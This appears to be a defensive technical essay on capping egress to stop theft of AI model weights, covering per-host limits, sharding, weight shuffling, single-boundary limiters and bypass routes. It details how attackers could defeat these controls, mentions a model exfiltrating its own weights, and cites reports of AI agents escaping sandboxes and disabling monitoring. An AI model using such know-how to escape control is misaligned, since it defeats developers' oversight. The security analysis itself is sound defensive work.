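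That omission matters when each stream is a separate host. If the whole attack has a fixed daily chance of detection, moving from one host to 300 raises the success rate from 83 percent to over 99.9 percent, because the theft ends sooner. It is more realistic to give each compromised host its own 0.1 percent daily risk. The theft takes 185 host-days of sending, whether one host sends for 185 days or 185 hosts send for one day. If the risks are independent, the attacker's chance of success is 83 percent in both cases, so using 185 hosts shortens the theft by about six months without making detection more likely.

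Spreading the theft across more hosts raises the attacker's risk of detection if each break-in might be noticed. If the developer notices 1 percent of break-ins, an attacker who has to break into 300 hosts separately has only about a 5 percent chance of going unnoticed. This is the best case for per-host limits, and it depends on the hosts failing independently.

Hosts that serve the same model are unlikely to be compromised independently. They usually start from the same software image, a packaged copy of the operating system and programs. An orchestrator starts and updates the programs on all of them. An attacker who corrupts the image or takes over the orchestrator can compromise all 800 hosts with one break-in and, under the same assumption, has a 99 percent chance of going unnoticed.

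Attacks of this kind were common in the second half of 2026:

- **Updates.** Attackers poisoned updates to cPGuard, a server-security product, and compromised nearly 3,000 Linux servers, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Poison cPGuard Updates, Compromising Nearly 3,000 Servers* (2026).
- **Packages and images.** Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, reports that hackers used stolen access tokens to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM, which routes requests to language models. The malicious versions appeared on PyPI, the main public source of Python packages, and on Docker, a platform for sharing software images.
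- **Gateways.** Gund and Maniath (2026), in *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, examine attacks on exposed AI systems, including LiteLLM gateways, in which intruders harvested credentials. A gateway sits in front of many hosts, so credentials stored on it may open all of them.
- **Orchestrators.** Antipov (2026), in *Захватить Kubernetes и выгнать соседей* ("Seize Kubernetes and evict the neighbours"), describes a worm that takes over Kubernetes, a widely used orchestrator. Its creators tested it for three weeks and then began infecting servers en masse.

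None of these reports involves a cluster that holds a frontier model's weights, and a frontier developer presumably checks its images and updates more carefully than most server owners do. But the cPGuard attack alone reached more than three times as many servers as the example cluster contains.

The shared cause could also be the model itself. An AI model trying to copy out its own weights is already running on every replica, and a technique that lets it escape the serving software on one host would probably work on the others.

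The developer could divide the cluster so that no single failure reaches all of it. With four groups of 200 hosts, each with its own image and orchestrator, an attacker who compromises one group needs 22 hours to steal the weights instead of 5.6. Making the theft take at least a week would require groups of at most 26 hosts, so the developer would have to build and manage 31 of them. The groups would still share some things, such as the model's own code or the engineers who maintain them.

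### What a per-host limit still does

Some compromises affect only one machine, for example when an intruder steals a login that works on a single host. The 1 Mbit/s cap is very effective against these. If staff find the intruder after a week, at most 76 GB will have left, which is under 4 percent of the model.

The cap also forces an impatient attacker to compromise more hosts. Stealing the full 2 TB within a week takes at least 27 hosts, and doing it within a day takes at least 186. The attacker would probably get that many by compromising the image or the orchestrator. A developer has only a few such systems and can guard them more closely than 800 hosts, for instance by requiring two people to approve every new image.

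A limiter that counts each host's traffic separately can also show which host is sending abnormal traffic. Suppose one host in a cluster of 800 sends at its full cap of 1 Mbit/s instead of the usual 160 kbit/s. Its own count rises to about six times the usual level, but the cluster's total rises by less than 0.7 percent, which nobody watching only the total would notice. Staff can then disconnect that host and leave the others running.

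Rinberg and colleagues recommend a similar response when their checks flag a model's outputs. They would quarantine machines whose outputs are repeatedly flagged, and compare records of the user, the accelerator and the software version to locate the compromise. Traffic counts could support a similar comparison. If 300 hosts exceed their usual output on the same day and all started from the same image, the image is the obvious place to look. Counts are less useful against an attacker who adds only a little to each host's normal traffic, and detecting such small increases takes statistical alarms.

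All of these benefits depend on a limiter that the attacker can't reach. Snowflake designed its bandwidth limits mainly to share capacity fairly among customers, and enforces them on the compute node itself. When checking destinations, however, Sharma and colleagues assume that a node may be compromised, so separate proxy servers recheck where each packet is going, using rules that the node can't alter without invalidating their digital signature. Such proxies could also count each host's bytes.

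## Weights divided into shards and copied many times

The theft times so far assume any host can send any part of the model. In the example cluster, however, each host stores only its own 250 GB shard. If hosts can't read one another's shards, an attacker who takes over one host can get at most an eighth of the model, however long they wait. How much this limits theft depends on how the developer divides and copies the model and how freely data moves inside the cluster.

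### What each host holds

A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer consists mostly of large matrices of weights. In *pipeline parallelism*, each host holds several consecutive layers and passes its results to the host with the next layers. In *tensor parallelism*, each accelerator holds a slice of every matrix, and all of them work on the same token and exchange intermediate results in every layer. In *expert parallelism*, which is used for mixture-of-experts models, each accelerator holds a few of the experts, and the system sends each token to the accelerators that hold the experts selected for it. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains that this avoids the exchange of intermediate results that tensor parallelism requires.

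The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published its layout for V3 and R1, two models with the same architecture and 671 billion parameters. Each expert layer has a shared expert and 256 routed experts, eight of which work on each token. DeepSeek uses separate groups of hosts for reading prompts and for writing answers, with eight accelerators per host. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), each accelerator in a prompt-reading group holds nine routed experts per layer, and each in an answer-writing group holds two. Every accelerator also holds the shared expert and the attention weights, which all tokens use.

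The model uses 37 billion parameters for any one token. If that figure covers 8 of the 256 routed experts and everything else in the model, the routed experts contain about 654 billion parameters and the rest about 17 billion. At one byte per parameter, this gives a rough estimate of what each host holds:

| | Prompt-reading group | Answer-writing group |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts in the group | 4 | 18 |
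| Routed experts on each host, per layer | 72 | 16 |
| Weights on each host | about 200 GB | about 57 GB |
| Share of the model | about 30% | about 9% |

DeepSeek keeps 32 spare copies of busy experts in each group, so the expert counts include some duplicates. Even so, one prompt-reading host probably holds more than 25 percent of the model, the share of a mixture-of-experts model that RAND thought might provide dangerous capabilities.

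The experts stored on a host also change. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes adjusting the duplicated experts periodically, for example every ten minutes, to match the load. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes a service that counts the tokens sent to each expert and copies the busiest experts into spare slots. An intruder who stays on one host can therefore collect more experts than the host held at first, though mainly the busiest ones.

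Wenxuecity (2025), a Chinese-language website, relayed DeepSeek's own figures for one day in February 2025. The service used 278 hosts at its peak and about 227 on average, and it produced 168 billion output tokens. At 4 bytes a token, that is about 3 GB per host per day, not far from the 1.73 GB in the invented cluster. If each copy of the model takes 4 to 18 hosts, 278 hosts would hold between 15 and 69 copies. DeepSeek's newer V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the model's serving system as largely inherited from V3.

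Training clusters often divide the weights differently, using *fully sharded training*, in which each accelerator stores only a slice of the weights. When an accelerator needs a layer, it fetches the missing slices from the others and discards them after use. The whole model therefore passes through every accelerator during each training step, so an intruder on one host could copy all of it without breaking into the other hosts.

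### From eight hosts to eight hundred

Suppose each host in the example can send only its own shard, at the 1 Mbit/s cap from the previous section, or 10.8 GB a day. The eight hosts of one replica then need 23 days to send 250 GB each. They would take just as long if each held the full model, so sharding doesn't slow this attacker. Its only effect is to prevent theft from fewer than eight hosts, or from eight that don't hold all the shards between them. An attacker who takes over hosts at random needs more than 20 on average to get all the shards.

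Sharding also reduces how much each host has to send. A single host with the whole model would have to send 2 TB, which is much more conspicuous than the 250 GB in one shard. Copying reduces the amount further, because each shard is on 100 hosts and each of them can send a different hundredth of it. All 800 hosts then send 2.5 GB each, and the theft takes 5.6 hours, as it did without sharding.

In general, the theft takes

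T = the largest value of mⱼ / Rⱼ over all shards j,

where *mⱼ* is the size of shard *j* and *Rⱼ* is the combined cap of the controlled hosts that hold it. The shard with the least bandwidth for its size finishes last. If the attacker controls 300 hosts spread evenly over the shards, the answer is 15 hours, as before. If the 300 are random, the scarcest shard will typically be on about 31 of them, and the theft takes about 18 hours. Sharding adds only three hours.

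Lifetime budgets add up across hosts, so if host *i* has a budget of *Bᵢ* bytes, an attacker who controls all *N* hosts can take at most *B₁ + … + B_N* bytes. If this sum is less than the model's size *M*, the full model can't get out. If the sum is at least *M* and any host can send any part, the attacker can cut the model into pieces that fit the budgets and send them all. In that case, lifetime budgets stop the theft only if

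B₁ + B₂ + … + B_N < M.

If each host can send only its own shard, the attacker cannot complete the model as long as the budgets of the hosts holding one of the shards add up to less than that shard's size. This requirement is slightly weaker than limiting the total across all hosts, but with equal budgets it makes no difference in the example. Keeping the total of 800 budgets below 2 TB and keeping the total of 100 budgets below 250 GB both require less than 2.5 GB per host, which ordinary service uses up in 35 hours.

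*M* should also be the size of the smallest useful copy. Brown and colleagues compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, to 1.15 bits per parameter and then retrained it on a billion tokens. The compressed model scored 54.9 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, compared with 56.5 percent for the original. If the 2 TB example model uses 16 bits per parameter, the same compression would shrink it to 144 GB. Each host's lifetime budget would then have to be under 180 MB, or two and a half hours of normal output.

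Unequal budgets can protect the weights better under pipeline parallelism. Only the hosts with the last layers produce finished tokens, so the other 700 don't need a connection to customers, and the developer can set their budgets close to zero. An attacker who couldn't move shards between hosts would get only the last eighth of the model. This doesn't work with DeepSeek's layout, in which every accelerator in a group that generates answers handles some requests from start to finish and uses the others only for their experts.

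### Relaying shards through the internal network

If hosts can read one another's shards, the attacker does not need to control a particular set of hosts. One host can fetch the other seven shards and send out all eight. If only 100 hosts have outbound connections, 700 others can pass their shards to them.

The internal network has to be fast for ordinary serving, so it would not keep a host from collecting the seven shards it lacks. *FlashNext-RL* (2026), a study of a reinforcement-learning system, reports a speed of about 390 GB a second between two machines. At that speed, the seven shards would reach the host in four and a half seconds.

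Large internal transfers can also be routine. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by training on its own attempts at tasks, and developers repeatedly copy the updated weights from the training machines to the machines that generate the attempts. *fabric-lib* (2025) reports copying the weights of a trillion-parameter model from 256 training accelerators to 128 others in 1.3 seconds. *TENT* (2026) reports synchronising models of that size across hundreds of accelerators within tens of seconds. A terabyte moving between hosts is no reason for an alarm in a cluster that does this all day, though it would be more unusual in one that only serves customers.

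The attacker may not need to break into the hosts that hold the other shards, because many systems keep the full model somewhere central. In Huawei's CloudMatrix384, hosts pool their main memory, and every processor can read the pool directly. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* reports that a single 671 GB copy there can supply eight running instances of the model, each of which loads it in about five seconds. The pool keeps different tenants' data apart, but a host that serves a model needs to read that model. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a similar arrangement in training. DeepSeek used more than ten specialist models to teach the final one and kept all their weights in central storage, where the training system loaded them on demand. An intruder with the training system's access could take several models.

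Weight updates can create another central point because, as *fabric-lib* notes, existing systems often collect the full weights on one training accelerator before distributing them. In the *fabric-lib* design, each training accelerator sends its part directly to the accelerators that need it. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) also describes direct transfers that bypass remote storage. Both systems use direct transfer for speed, but it also means that no single machine has to handle the whole model.

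A developer could let each host read only its own shard from the central store. This is fairly simple if the layout never changes. But if the system reassigns experts every ten minutes, the permissions have to change just as often, and the program that grants them becomes an obvious target.

Capping traffic between the hosts of a replica helps little. Brown and colleagues propose internal transfer limits between the language-model servers and the separate modules that produce images or speech, but the hosts of a replica need much more bandwidth to work together. Suppose the example model uses pipeline parallelism and, like DeepSeek-R1, represents each token between layers as 7,168 numbers of 2 bytes each. A replica produces 40,000 tokens a second, so each link in the chain has to carry 573 MB a second. Even if the developer capped the links at that rate, the seven missing shards could reach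 the last host in 51 minutes. An attacker who used only a tenth of the capacity, to keep the service running, would need eight and a half hours. Expert parallelism needs even more bandwidth because each token goes to several experts in every layer.

Links between replicas are easier to restrict, because each replica can produce tokens without the others. The developer could cut these links or allow only a little management traffic. On its own, this wouldn't slow an attacker who controls all 800 hosts. Every replica has the same weights, so the 100 hosts with the first shard can each send a different hundredth of it without communicating with one another.

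### Giving each replica different weights

An attack that assembles the weights from pieces of different replicas would fail if those pieces didn't fit together. Redwood Research suggests regularly changing the weights in ways that don't affect the model's output, for example by shuffling the order of its neurons. Brown and colleagues trace the idea to a 2023 note by Buck Shlegeris.

A layer with two neurons and two inputs shows why shuffling works. Neuron A gives its inputs the weights 1 and 2, and its output has the weight 3. Neuron B has input weights 4 and 5 and output weight 6. The layer computes

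3·f(x₁ + 2x₂) + 6·f(4x₁ + 5x₂),

where *f* is a fixed function. A replica that stores B before A computes the same sum. But a thief who joins the input weights from one replica to the output weights from the other, in the order in which they find them, gets

6·f(x₁ + 2x₂) + 3·f(4x₁ + 5x₂),

which is a different function. A real layer has thousands of neurons, so a thief can't find the right order by trying them all.

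The table shows how long an attacker with all 800 hosts would need if such shuffling worked perfectly, again with a cap of 1 Mbit/s per host.

| | Same weights in every replica | Different weights in each replica |
|---|---|---|
| Replicas can exchange data | 5.6 hours | 5.6 hours |
| Replicas can't exchange data | 5.6 hours | 23 days |

The developer needs both measures. If the replicas can exchange data, the attacker can copy one replica's shards to all 800 hosts and send a piece from each. Otherwise, every useful piece has to leave through the eight hosts that hold that version of the weights.

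The gain would be even larger for lifetime budgets. The hosts' budgets would have to total less than the model's size only within each replica, so each host could send up to 250 GB instead of 2.5 GB. Normal service would use up that budget in about 145 days, or in about ten days if the budget were small enough to protect a 144 GB compressed copy.

Changing the weights over time could help in the same way. If pieces from before and after a change don't fit together, each change can restart the lifetime budgets without the developer having to train a new model. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) tested frequent changes in a system meant to let strangers train and run a model together without any of them obtaining all of it. Each participant holds one pipeline stage, a run of consecutive layers. From time to time, the system picks a random invertible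 matrix *T*, multiplies the last weights of one stage by *T*, and multiplies the first weights of the next stage by its inverse. The two multiplications cancel out only if the stages come from the same period.

After 10,000 such changes, two small models predicted text practically as well as before. Making one change every 30 seconds increased response times by 3 percent and memory use by 10 percent. At the capped rate, the 800 hosts in the example could together send only 3 GB in 30 seconds, or 0.15 percent of the model.

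Long and colleagues estimate an attacker's chance of collecting a matching set of stages as roughly (*n* − 2)(3*pR*)^*S*, where *n* is the number of periods, *p* is the share of machines the attacker controls, *R* is the number of replicas and *S* is the number of stages. All replicas of a stage change in the same way, so the estimate is small only if *R* is small. In the example, an attacker with 8 of the 800 hosts has *p* = 0.01. With *R* = 100 and *S* = 8, the term in brackets is 3, so the estimate exceeds 1 and gives no assurance of protection. To avoid this, the developer would have to change each replica separately.

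### Making the pieces fit again

An attacker can get around changes over time by saving a copy of each shard before the next change and sending from that copy for as long as necessary. In Brown and colleagues' version, the developer wipes the accelerators' memory at each change, but this doesn't remove a copy on the host's disk. To prevent this, the developer would have to use hosts with no room for an extra 250 GB, or erase the hosts completely at every change.

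Saved copies don't help the attacker combine different replicas. For that, each compromised host has to convert its weights to a standard form, a step Brown and colleagues call canonicalisation, before sending them. If a host holds both the input and output weights of shuffled neurons, it can easily convert them by sorting the neurons by a value that shuffling doesn't change, such as the sum of the squares of each neuron's input weights. This gives every replica the same order.

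Brown and colleagues tested a more thorough disguise, which applies to the attention layers. An attention layer decides how much each token should draw on the others by using two matrices, *W_Q* and *W_K*. Only their product *W_Qᵀ W_K* affects these decisions. The developer can therefore pick any invertible matrix *O* and replace the two matrices with

W_Q′ = O⁻ᵀ W_Q and W_K′ = O W_K,

because *O* cancels out of the product. Both matrices look completely different after each change.

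However, the product itself stays the same, which gives the attacker a fixed reference. Brown and colleagues applied a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into two rotations and a list of scaling factors, to the product and used the rotations to bring different versions of the weights closer to a common form. Some of the effect of *O* remained, and they removed it by training. They put one realigned layer from Qwen2.5-1.5B into the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B and trained only the rotations that connected the two. Within tens of training steps, the layer worked again and the MMLU score recovered.

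They made far less progress when they realigned every layer of the full model and tried to relearn them all together. They therefore propose repairing one layer at a time and copying each into the full model, but they didn't carry out that last step. The experiment shows that an attacker can undo the disguise with few resources for one layer of a small model, but not what resources a frontier model would require.

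The attack may take less computation than their method suggests. An attacker with both matrices on one host could compute their product and split it by a fixed rule into two new matrices. These would work as well as the originals and would be the same for every choice of *O*, so they would need no training, at least in this simplified form of attention. Decomposing a matrix with a few thousand rows takes at most minutes on a server, and a server that already runs a frontier model has computing power to spare, so converting the weights unnoticed at every change may be easier than Redwood Research hoped.

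Brown and colleagues also tried adding noise to the weights to disrupt the decomposition. The noise raised the error by nearly 50 percent but lowered the model's MMLU score by 6 percent, and they expect a capable attacker could filter it out. They conclude that changing the weights isn't enough on its own.

Long and colleagues found much more resistance. When a model was assembled from pieces saved at different periods, repairing it by further training took at least 60 percent as many tokens as training it from scratch. One likely reason is that their random matrices sit between stages on different machines, so a participant sees only one side of each. They also assume that no attacker ever controls all the stages at once. That is reasonable for a crowd of strangers, but not for an attacker who has taken over a whole replica and can use its eight hosts to compute a standard form together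 over their internal network.

Frequent changes may even help the attacker. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines models that run on customers' own devices, where a secure chip disguises the weights before the main processor uses them. The paper's attack collects several disguised versions of the same weights, lines them up and compares them to remove part of the disguise. It recovered close imitations of models protected by several published methods. However, it also relied on the public model from which the developer had built the protected one, and frontier models are usually not built from a public model. Zhou and colleagues then designed a stronger disguise that mixes both the rows and the columns of each matrix. It defeated the original attack, but they did not test it against an attack adapted to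 it.

Until a disguise withstands attackers who know how it works, the developer can't count on 250 GB per host being safe. It is safer to assume that pieces from all 100 replicas will fit together, so the budgets of all 800 hosts must add up to less than the size of one model.

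## Measuring the total at a single boundary

The simplest way to cap the total is to send all outbound data through one link and put the limiter there. If that link carries at most *R* bytes a second, sending a model of size *M* takes at least

T = M / R,

however many hosts the attacker controls. The layout of the shards and the number of replicas don't matter either, because every byte has to pass the same limiter.

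Suppose the developer of the example cluster caps the link at 200 Mbit/s, somewhat above the normal 128 Mbit/s. Sending 2 TB then takes at least 22 hours, whether from one host or 800. With per-host caps of 1 Mbit/s, it took 5.6 hours from 800 hosts and 185 days from one. The single boundary is therefore better against an attacker who controls the whole cluster, but much worse against one who controls a single host. A good reason to keep the per-host caps as well is that, without them, a single host can use all the capacity customers leave free, which is enough to send the model in about two and a half days.

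The developer also has to choose where to draw the boundary. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) reports that a service that streams its answers token by token wraps each token in about 200 bytes of packaging. If the example service added this packaging inside the boundary, its output would grow from 128 Mbit/s to 6.5 Gbit/s, and a cap high enough to allow that traffic would let an attacker steal the model in 41 minutes. The packaging therefore has to be added outside the boundary, for example in the outer data centre that Redwood Research proposes for dealing with customers.

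### One cable and several counters

Greenblatt's design for Redwood Research starts with a building that has thick concrete walls, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, and a single entrance for people, electricity and data cables. Once the weights are inside, nothing leaves except staff, whom guards search and scan. Maintenance workers go in groups of, say, five and watch one another.

The cable that carries data out gets the most attention:

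1. Optical splitters divide the light in the fibre, so that part of it continues to the outside and part goes to a counter. A splitter is a passive piece of glass with no software to attack.
2. Several counters of entirely different designs each measure the total. The developer could have some of them made by an unusual manufacturing process, in case ordinary chips contain a backdoor. The counters need no network connection and can simply show the total on a display.
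3. The cable itself can physically carry only a limited rate, so sending the whole model would take a long time even if every counter failed.

A counter behind a splitter receives only a copy of the traffic, so it can't block anything. To enforce a budget, it needs a separate way to cut the link, such as a relay. If there are several counters, the developer also has to decide what happens when they disagree. If any one of them can cut the link, an attacker has to falsify all of them to exceed the budget, but a single faulty counter can stop the service. If two out of three have to agree, one fault does no harm, but the attacker only has to falsify two.

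Traffic counts differ slightly even when nobody has tampered with the counters. *CrossCheck* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) compared counts over five-minute periods in a large operator's network. The counts at the two ends of a link differed by less than 4 percent for 95 percent of links. Traffic into and out of a single router matched within 0.21 percent for 95 percent of routers. In the example cluster, an attacker who kept the stolen traffic within a 4 percent discrepancy could send the model in 36 days, while one who kept it within 0.21 percent would need almost two years. Much of the difference between counts probably comes from reading the counters at slightly different moments. These errors don't accumulate, so the developer should compare running totals over weeks as well as short-term rates.

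Krentsel and colleagues built their system to catch bugs. It compares several estimates of the traffic on each link and settles disagreements by vote. One estimate comes from what the hosts report, which helps when a router is faulty, but a developer who expects compromised hosts should leave that estimate out.

A physical cap is available only in coarse steps. Ordinary Ethernet equipment runs at 10 Mbit/s, 100 Mbit/s, 1 Gbit/s and higher speeds. One 100 Mbit/s link is too slow for the example's customers, and a 1 Gbit/s link could carry the model out in 4.4 hours. Two 100 Mbit/s links give the 200 Mbit/s assumed above. The hardware also has to be incapable of higher speeds, because a modern port set to 100 Mbit/s will usually run faster if someone changes the setting.

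Slow links delay incoming data, so a new 2 TB model would take 22 hours to arrive. Greenblatt suggests adding cables that can physically carry data only inwards, but doesn't know how easy they are to make. Such devices exist and are called data diodes. They have a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. With ordinary internet protocols, the receiving computer acknowledges the data it gets, so the developer would need special software or would have to send the acknowledgements out over the slow link. A one-way connection of 10 Gbit/s would deliver the new model within 27 minutes.

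Counting bytes also misses any information in the timing and order of packets. Cankaya and colleagues consider a 100 Gbit/s link on which a device collects packets and releases them every 10 milliseconds. By varying the number of packets in each batch, an attacker could convey about 19 bits per batch. At that rate, sending 2 TB would take more than 260 years. The order of the packets could encode far more, about 11 million bits per batch, if a batch held the maximum of 625,000 packets and the receiver could tell them all apart. But that is only about 1 percent of what the link carries openly, so a budget in bytes is still nearly right. Greenblatt also expects such channels to be negligible. However, keeping them negligible may require the computers that operate the cable to stay uncompromised, whereas an accurate byte count needs only one uncompromised monitor.

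Greenblatt is not a security specialist and spent about four hours on the post. The suitably modest conclusion is that a highly committed civilian organisation could probably track and control its total uploads securely, except against extreme attacks.

### Weight Enclaves

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* turns a similar idea into formal requirements. Lisa Thiergart and five co-authors wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from AI developers. Version 0.1, from March 2026, is a preliminary draft. The standard adds guidance to NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls, and keeps the catalogue's numbering.

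The standard places two boundaries around the weights. The outer one surrounds the SL5 Network, which may link several of the developer's own sites but has no connection to any external network. Inside it are *Weight Enclaves*, smaller networks for systems that need direct access to the weights, such as training, inference and fine-tuning systems. Enclaves run only code that the developer has tested and signed, and nobody may program interactively inside them. Researchers and their experiments stay in the wider network and receive the model's outputs across the enclave's boundary. Redwood Research has a comparable arrangement, with a data centre for approved researchers between the inner and outer ones and upload limits at each step.

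Control SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration", requires a physical, hardware-enforced limit on outbound bandwidth at the enclave's boundary, which holds even if an attacker gets past everything else. Bandwidth accounting, traffic analysis and checks for hidden messages are further layers. The control depends on the model being much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. If it isn't, the developer needs other controls.

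Accounting is more than a backup to a hardware limit, because it allows a much faster link under the same yearly cap. RAND's example of 5 percent of the model a year is 100 GB for the 2 TB model. To guarantee that cap through hardware alone, the link would have to run at about 25 kbit/s, which is very slow for anyone waiting for a file. With a counter, the link could run at 10 Mbit/s and stop once it had sent 100 GB that year. If an attacker defeated the counter, stealing the full model would still take 18 days at the link's physical limit.

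The standard gives no figures and lists the right bandwidth thresholds as an open question. It also doesn't fit the example cluster very well, because the public can't reach anything in the SL5 Network. The standard's main use case is a developer whose models do AI research internally, so much of their output never has to leave the network.

Any transfer too large for the enclave's link has to go by encrypted physical media, under a related control, SC-7(21). A limiter on the link can't count data that leaves on a disk. The security of that data depends on the couriers, the people who approve the transfer (the standard calls for two of them for critical operations on the weights) and the encryption. A typical encryption key is only 32 bytes long, so a cap on volume can't stop it from leaving through the link. An attacker who stole the disk and sent the key out that way would have the whole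 model.

### Where the limiter sits

An attacker who can't get past a limiter may try to switch it off or falsify its count. How hard this is depends mostly on where the limiter runs.

| Position of the limiter | What the attacker must compromise | Traffic it can cap |
|---|---|---|
| Software on the host | The host itself | One host |
| Hypervisor | The hypervisor or the system beneath it | Virtual machines on one host |
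| Network card | The card's own software or its management connection | One host |
| Switch | The switch's software or the system that configures it | All hosts behind the switch |
| Gateway | The gateway's software or its administrators' accounts | Everything routed through it |
| Link hardware | The supply chain, or the physical site | Everything on the cable |

As already assumed, an attacker who compromises a host also compromises the software on it. That software can be wrong even without an attack. In one outage that Krentsel and colleagues studied, a faulty update made the hosts' traffic totals too low, and the network became severely congested because its controller planned for too little traffic.

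A *hypervisor*, the program that runs virtual machines, is a stronger place to measure egress if the attacker is confined to one of those machines. In *Airlock*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) doubt that the confinement will hold. They cite an OpenAI report on AI agents that escaped from several kinds of sandbox during training, and audits that found agents disabling monitoring and tampering with logs. They propose instead to run the agent and its supervisor in separate virtual machines, which the processor isolates from each other and from the host. All network and storage traffic must pass through the supervisor's machine, which checks it against a policy and logs it. A byte counter could run there too.

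This means the hypervisor no longer has to be trusted, but the processor, its firmware and the supervisor's own software still do. Abdollahi and colleagues also exclude physical attacks. In their prototype, the arrangement cut network throughput by 51 to 70 percent, which would be far too much for traffic between accelerators but hardly matters for a host that sends 160 kbit/s to customers.

Some network cards have their own processors, so they can enforce limits outside the host's control. *SADRA* (2026), a design for controlling access to shared computing resources, relies on such cards because they check every remote request and the host can't alter the check. Amazon's Nitro and NVIDIA's BlueField are existing products of this type.

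Whether a card has these properties can depend on how the developer configures it. NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation* describes three modes for BlueField. In one, the card's processor cores are unused and it works as an ordinary network adapter. In another, the default for many of the cards, the cores manage the traffic but the host is still trusted, so an administrator on the host can switch the card back to ordinary operation unless the developer has locked that option. In the "Zero Trust" mode, the host can't change the card's mode. The developer can also use this mode to stop the host from replacing the card's firmware or reading its hardware counters. Anyone who controls the card's operating system can lift those restrictions.

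To save time, a BlueField card's processor may examine only the first packet of each connection and leave the rest to a hardware switch on the card. A program that counted packets as they reached the processor would then miss nearly all the traffic in a long transfer, so the count has to come from the hardware switch.

A network card can cap only its own host, so with 800 hosts the total allowed is the sum of 800 separate limits. The switch is the first position in the table that can cap a group of hosts together. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which considers similar devices for enforcing treaties, finds that monitoring at network cards and switches would be easier to install than monitoring at the chips, though still a substantial challenge, and that it may reveal less about the computation. Having less of that information matters little here, because a budget needs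 only the number of bytes. However, switches and routers run complex software that can misreport traffic. Krentsel and colleagues describe a bug that made routers send some reports twice, with one of the two copies, chosen at random, giving the number of packets received as zero.

A gateway can filter outgoing traffic as well as count it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* recommends a "one-in-one-out" rule, under which a message may leave only if it answers a request from outside. An intruder inside the cluster would then also need an outside account to send the requests. But every such function adds software that the attacker can try to exploit, so it seems wise to put the elaborate checks on a gateway and follow it with a simple physical cap that doesn't depend on them.

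Cankaya and colleagues propose their gateway for inspections under international agreements, where a data centre's owner and the inspector distrust each other. Neither has to trust the other's processors, because splitters give each side a copy of those processors' output. A developer worried about insiders could similarly have two teams check each other's counters. The complete design is untested. A Python simulation reached about 39 Mbit/s, less than a third of the example cluster's normal output, although other researchers' hardware has rewritten packets in a similar way at 100 Gbit/s.

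Link hardware is the hardest of the six to defeat remotely, because an intruder who controls every computer on the site still can't make a transmitter run faster than it was built to. The remaining risks are that a component is secretly faster than its label or that someone swaps the cable.

### Routes around the boundary

All of this assumes that the capped link is the only way out. If other links have a combined capacity of *U*, the theft takes *M*/(*R* + *U*). A single forgotten 1 Gbit/s connection shortens it from 22 hours to 3.7 hours, so the cap on the main link does little to slow the theft.

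Most servers contain a *baseboard management controller*, a small second computer that lets administrators restart or repair the machine when its main system has failed. The controller often has its own port on a separate management network, which engineers may reach from an office or through a supplier's support connection. If a compromised host can pass data to its controller, the data can leave through this network. An attacker can also use the network to try to attack the limiter, because NVIDIA lists the management controller as one of the routes for administering a card in Zero Trust mode. The developer should therefore route the management network through the boundary too, and give it a very low cap.

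Storage is easier to overlook than the network. Abdollahi and colleagues treat both as exits and route both through the supervisor. This matters in a rented cloud because providers commonly offer private connections to their storage services that bypass the customer's internet gateway. A limiter on that gateway would not count weights that a host wrote to storage over such a connection, and someone elsewhere could then read them. Sharing a stored disk image with another account may not involve the hosts at all. The developer has to count data leaving storage as egress, or keep the storage inside the boundary and closed to other accounts. A developer who rents hosts also doesn't own the cables, so a physical cap needs the provider's cooperation.

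Other routes carry small amounts of data for routine purposes such as logging, backups, error reports, temperature readings and clock synchronisation. Anthropic had to trace flows like these before it could impose its limits. Each route must be included in the budget, even if it normally uses almost none of it.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* deals with routes that bypass the boundary mainly by banning them. It prohibits external connections and wireless devices, requires staff to remove or disable wireless parts in all equipment, and calls for shielding against signals that leak through the air or the power supply. The underlying NIST control also requires exfiltration tests at intervals each organisation chooses. A tester could send a harmless file of known size by every route they can find and check that the boundary's count rises by the same amount each time. During maintenance, staff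 could unplug the capped link and check whether anything inside can still reach the outside.

These tests find only the routes that somebody thinks to try, and a new one can appear the next day. Cankaya and colleagues state that their architecture depends on the gateway being the only channel, and they leave the physical monitoring needed to ensure this to others. Every single-boundary design depends on the same condition. The limit of *R·t* bytes applies to the traffic on one cable, and it limits how much of the weights could have left only if the inventory of exits is complete.

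### What a single boundary costs

Because traffic has to stop whenever the limiter is down, any fault at a single boundary stops the whole service.

If the developer ran a spare limiter alongside the first and each allowed 200 Mbit/s, the total would be 400 Mbit/s, halving the time for a theft to 11 hours. If each allowed 100 Mbit/s, the total would be right, but if one failed, the other would allow less than the 128 Mbit/s that customers need. A switch that can physically connect only one limiter at a time avoids both problems, but the spare then has to take over the count as well as the traffic.

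The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, placed in series, on links between sites, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. It doesn't extend this requirement to bandwidth limiters, but the same reasoning would apply. An attacker would have to defeat both limiters, but the failure of either would stop the service. If each were out of order for 9 hours a year, the link would be down for about 18. The standard leaves open how to provide spares for encryption devices that block traffic when they fail.

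Large sites may not be able to use a single device. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a big data centre would spread their gateway over many smaller ones, perhaps one for each group of several thousand chips, because a single device would have to track too many connections. A plain byte counter stores much less, and the capped traffic is small, so the example cluster could use one device. A site with many exits has to divide the total among several limiters.

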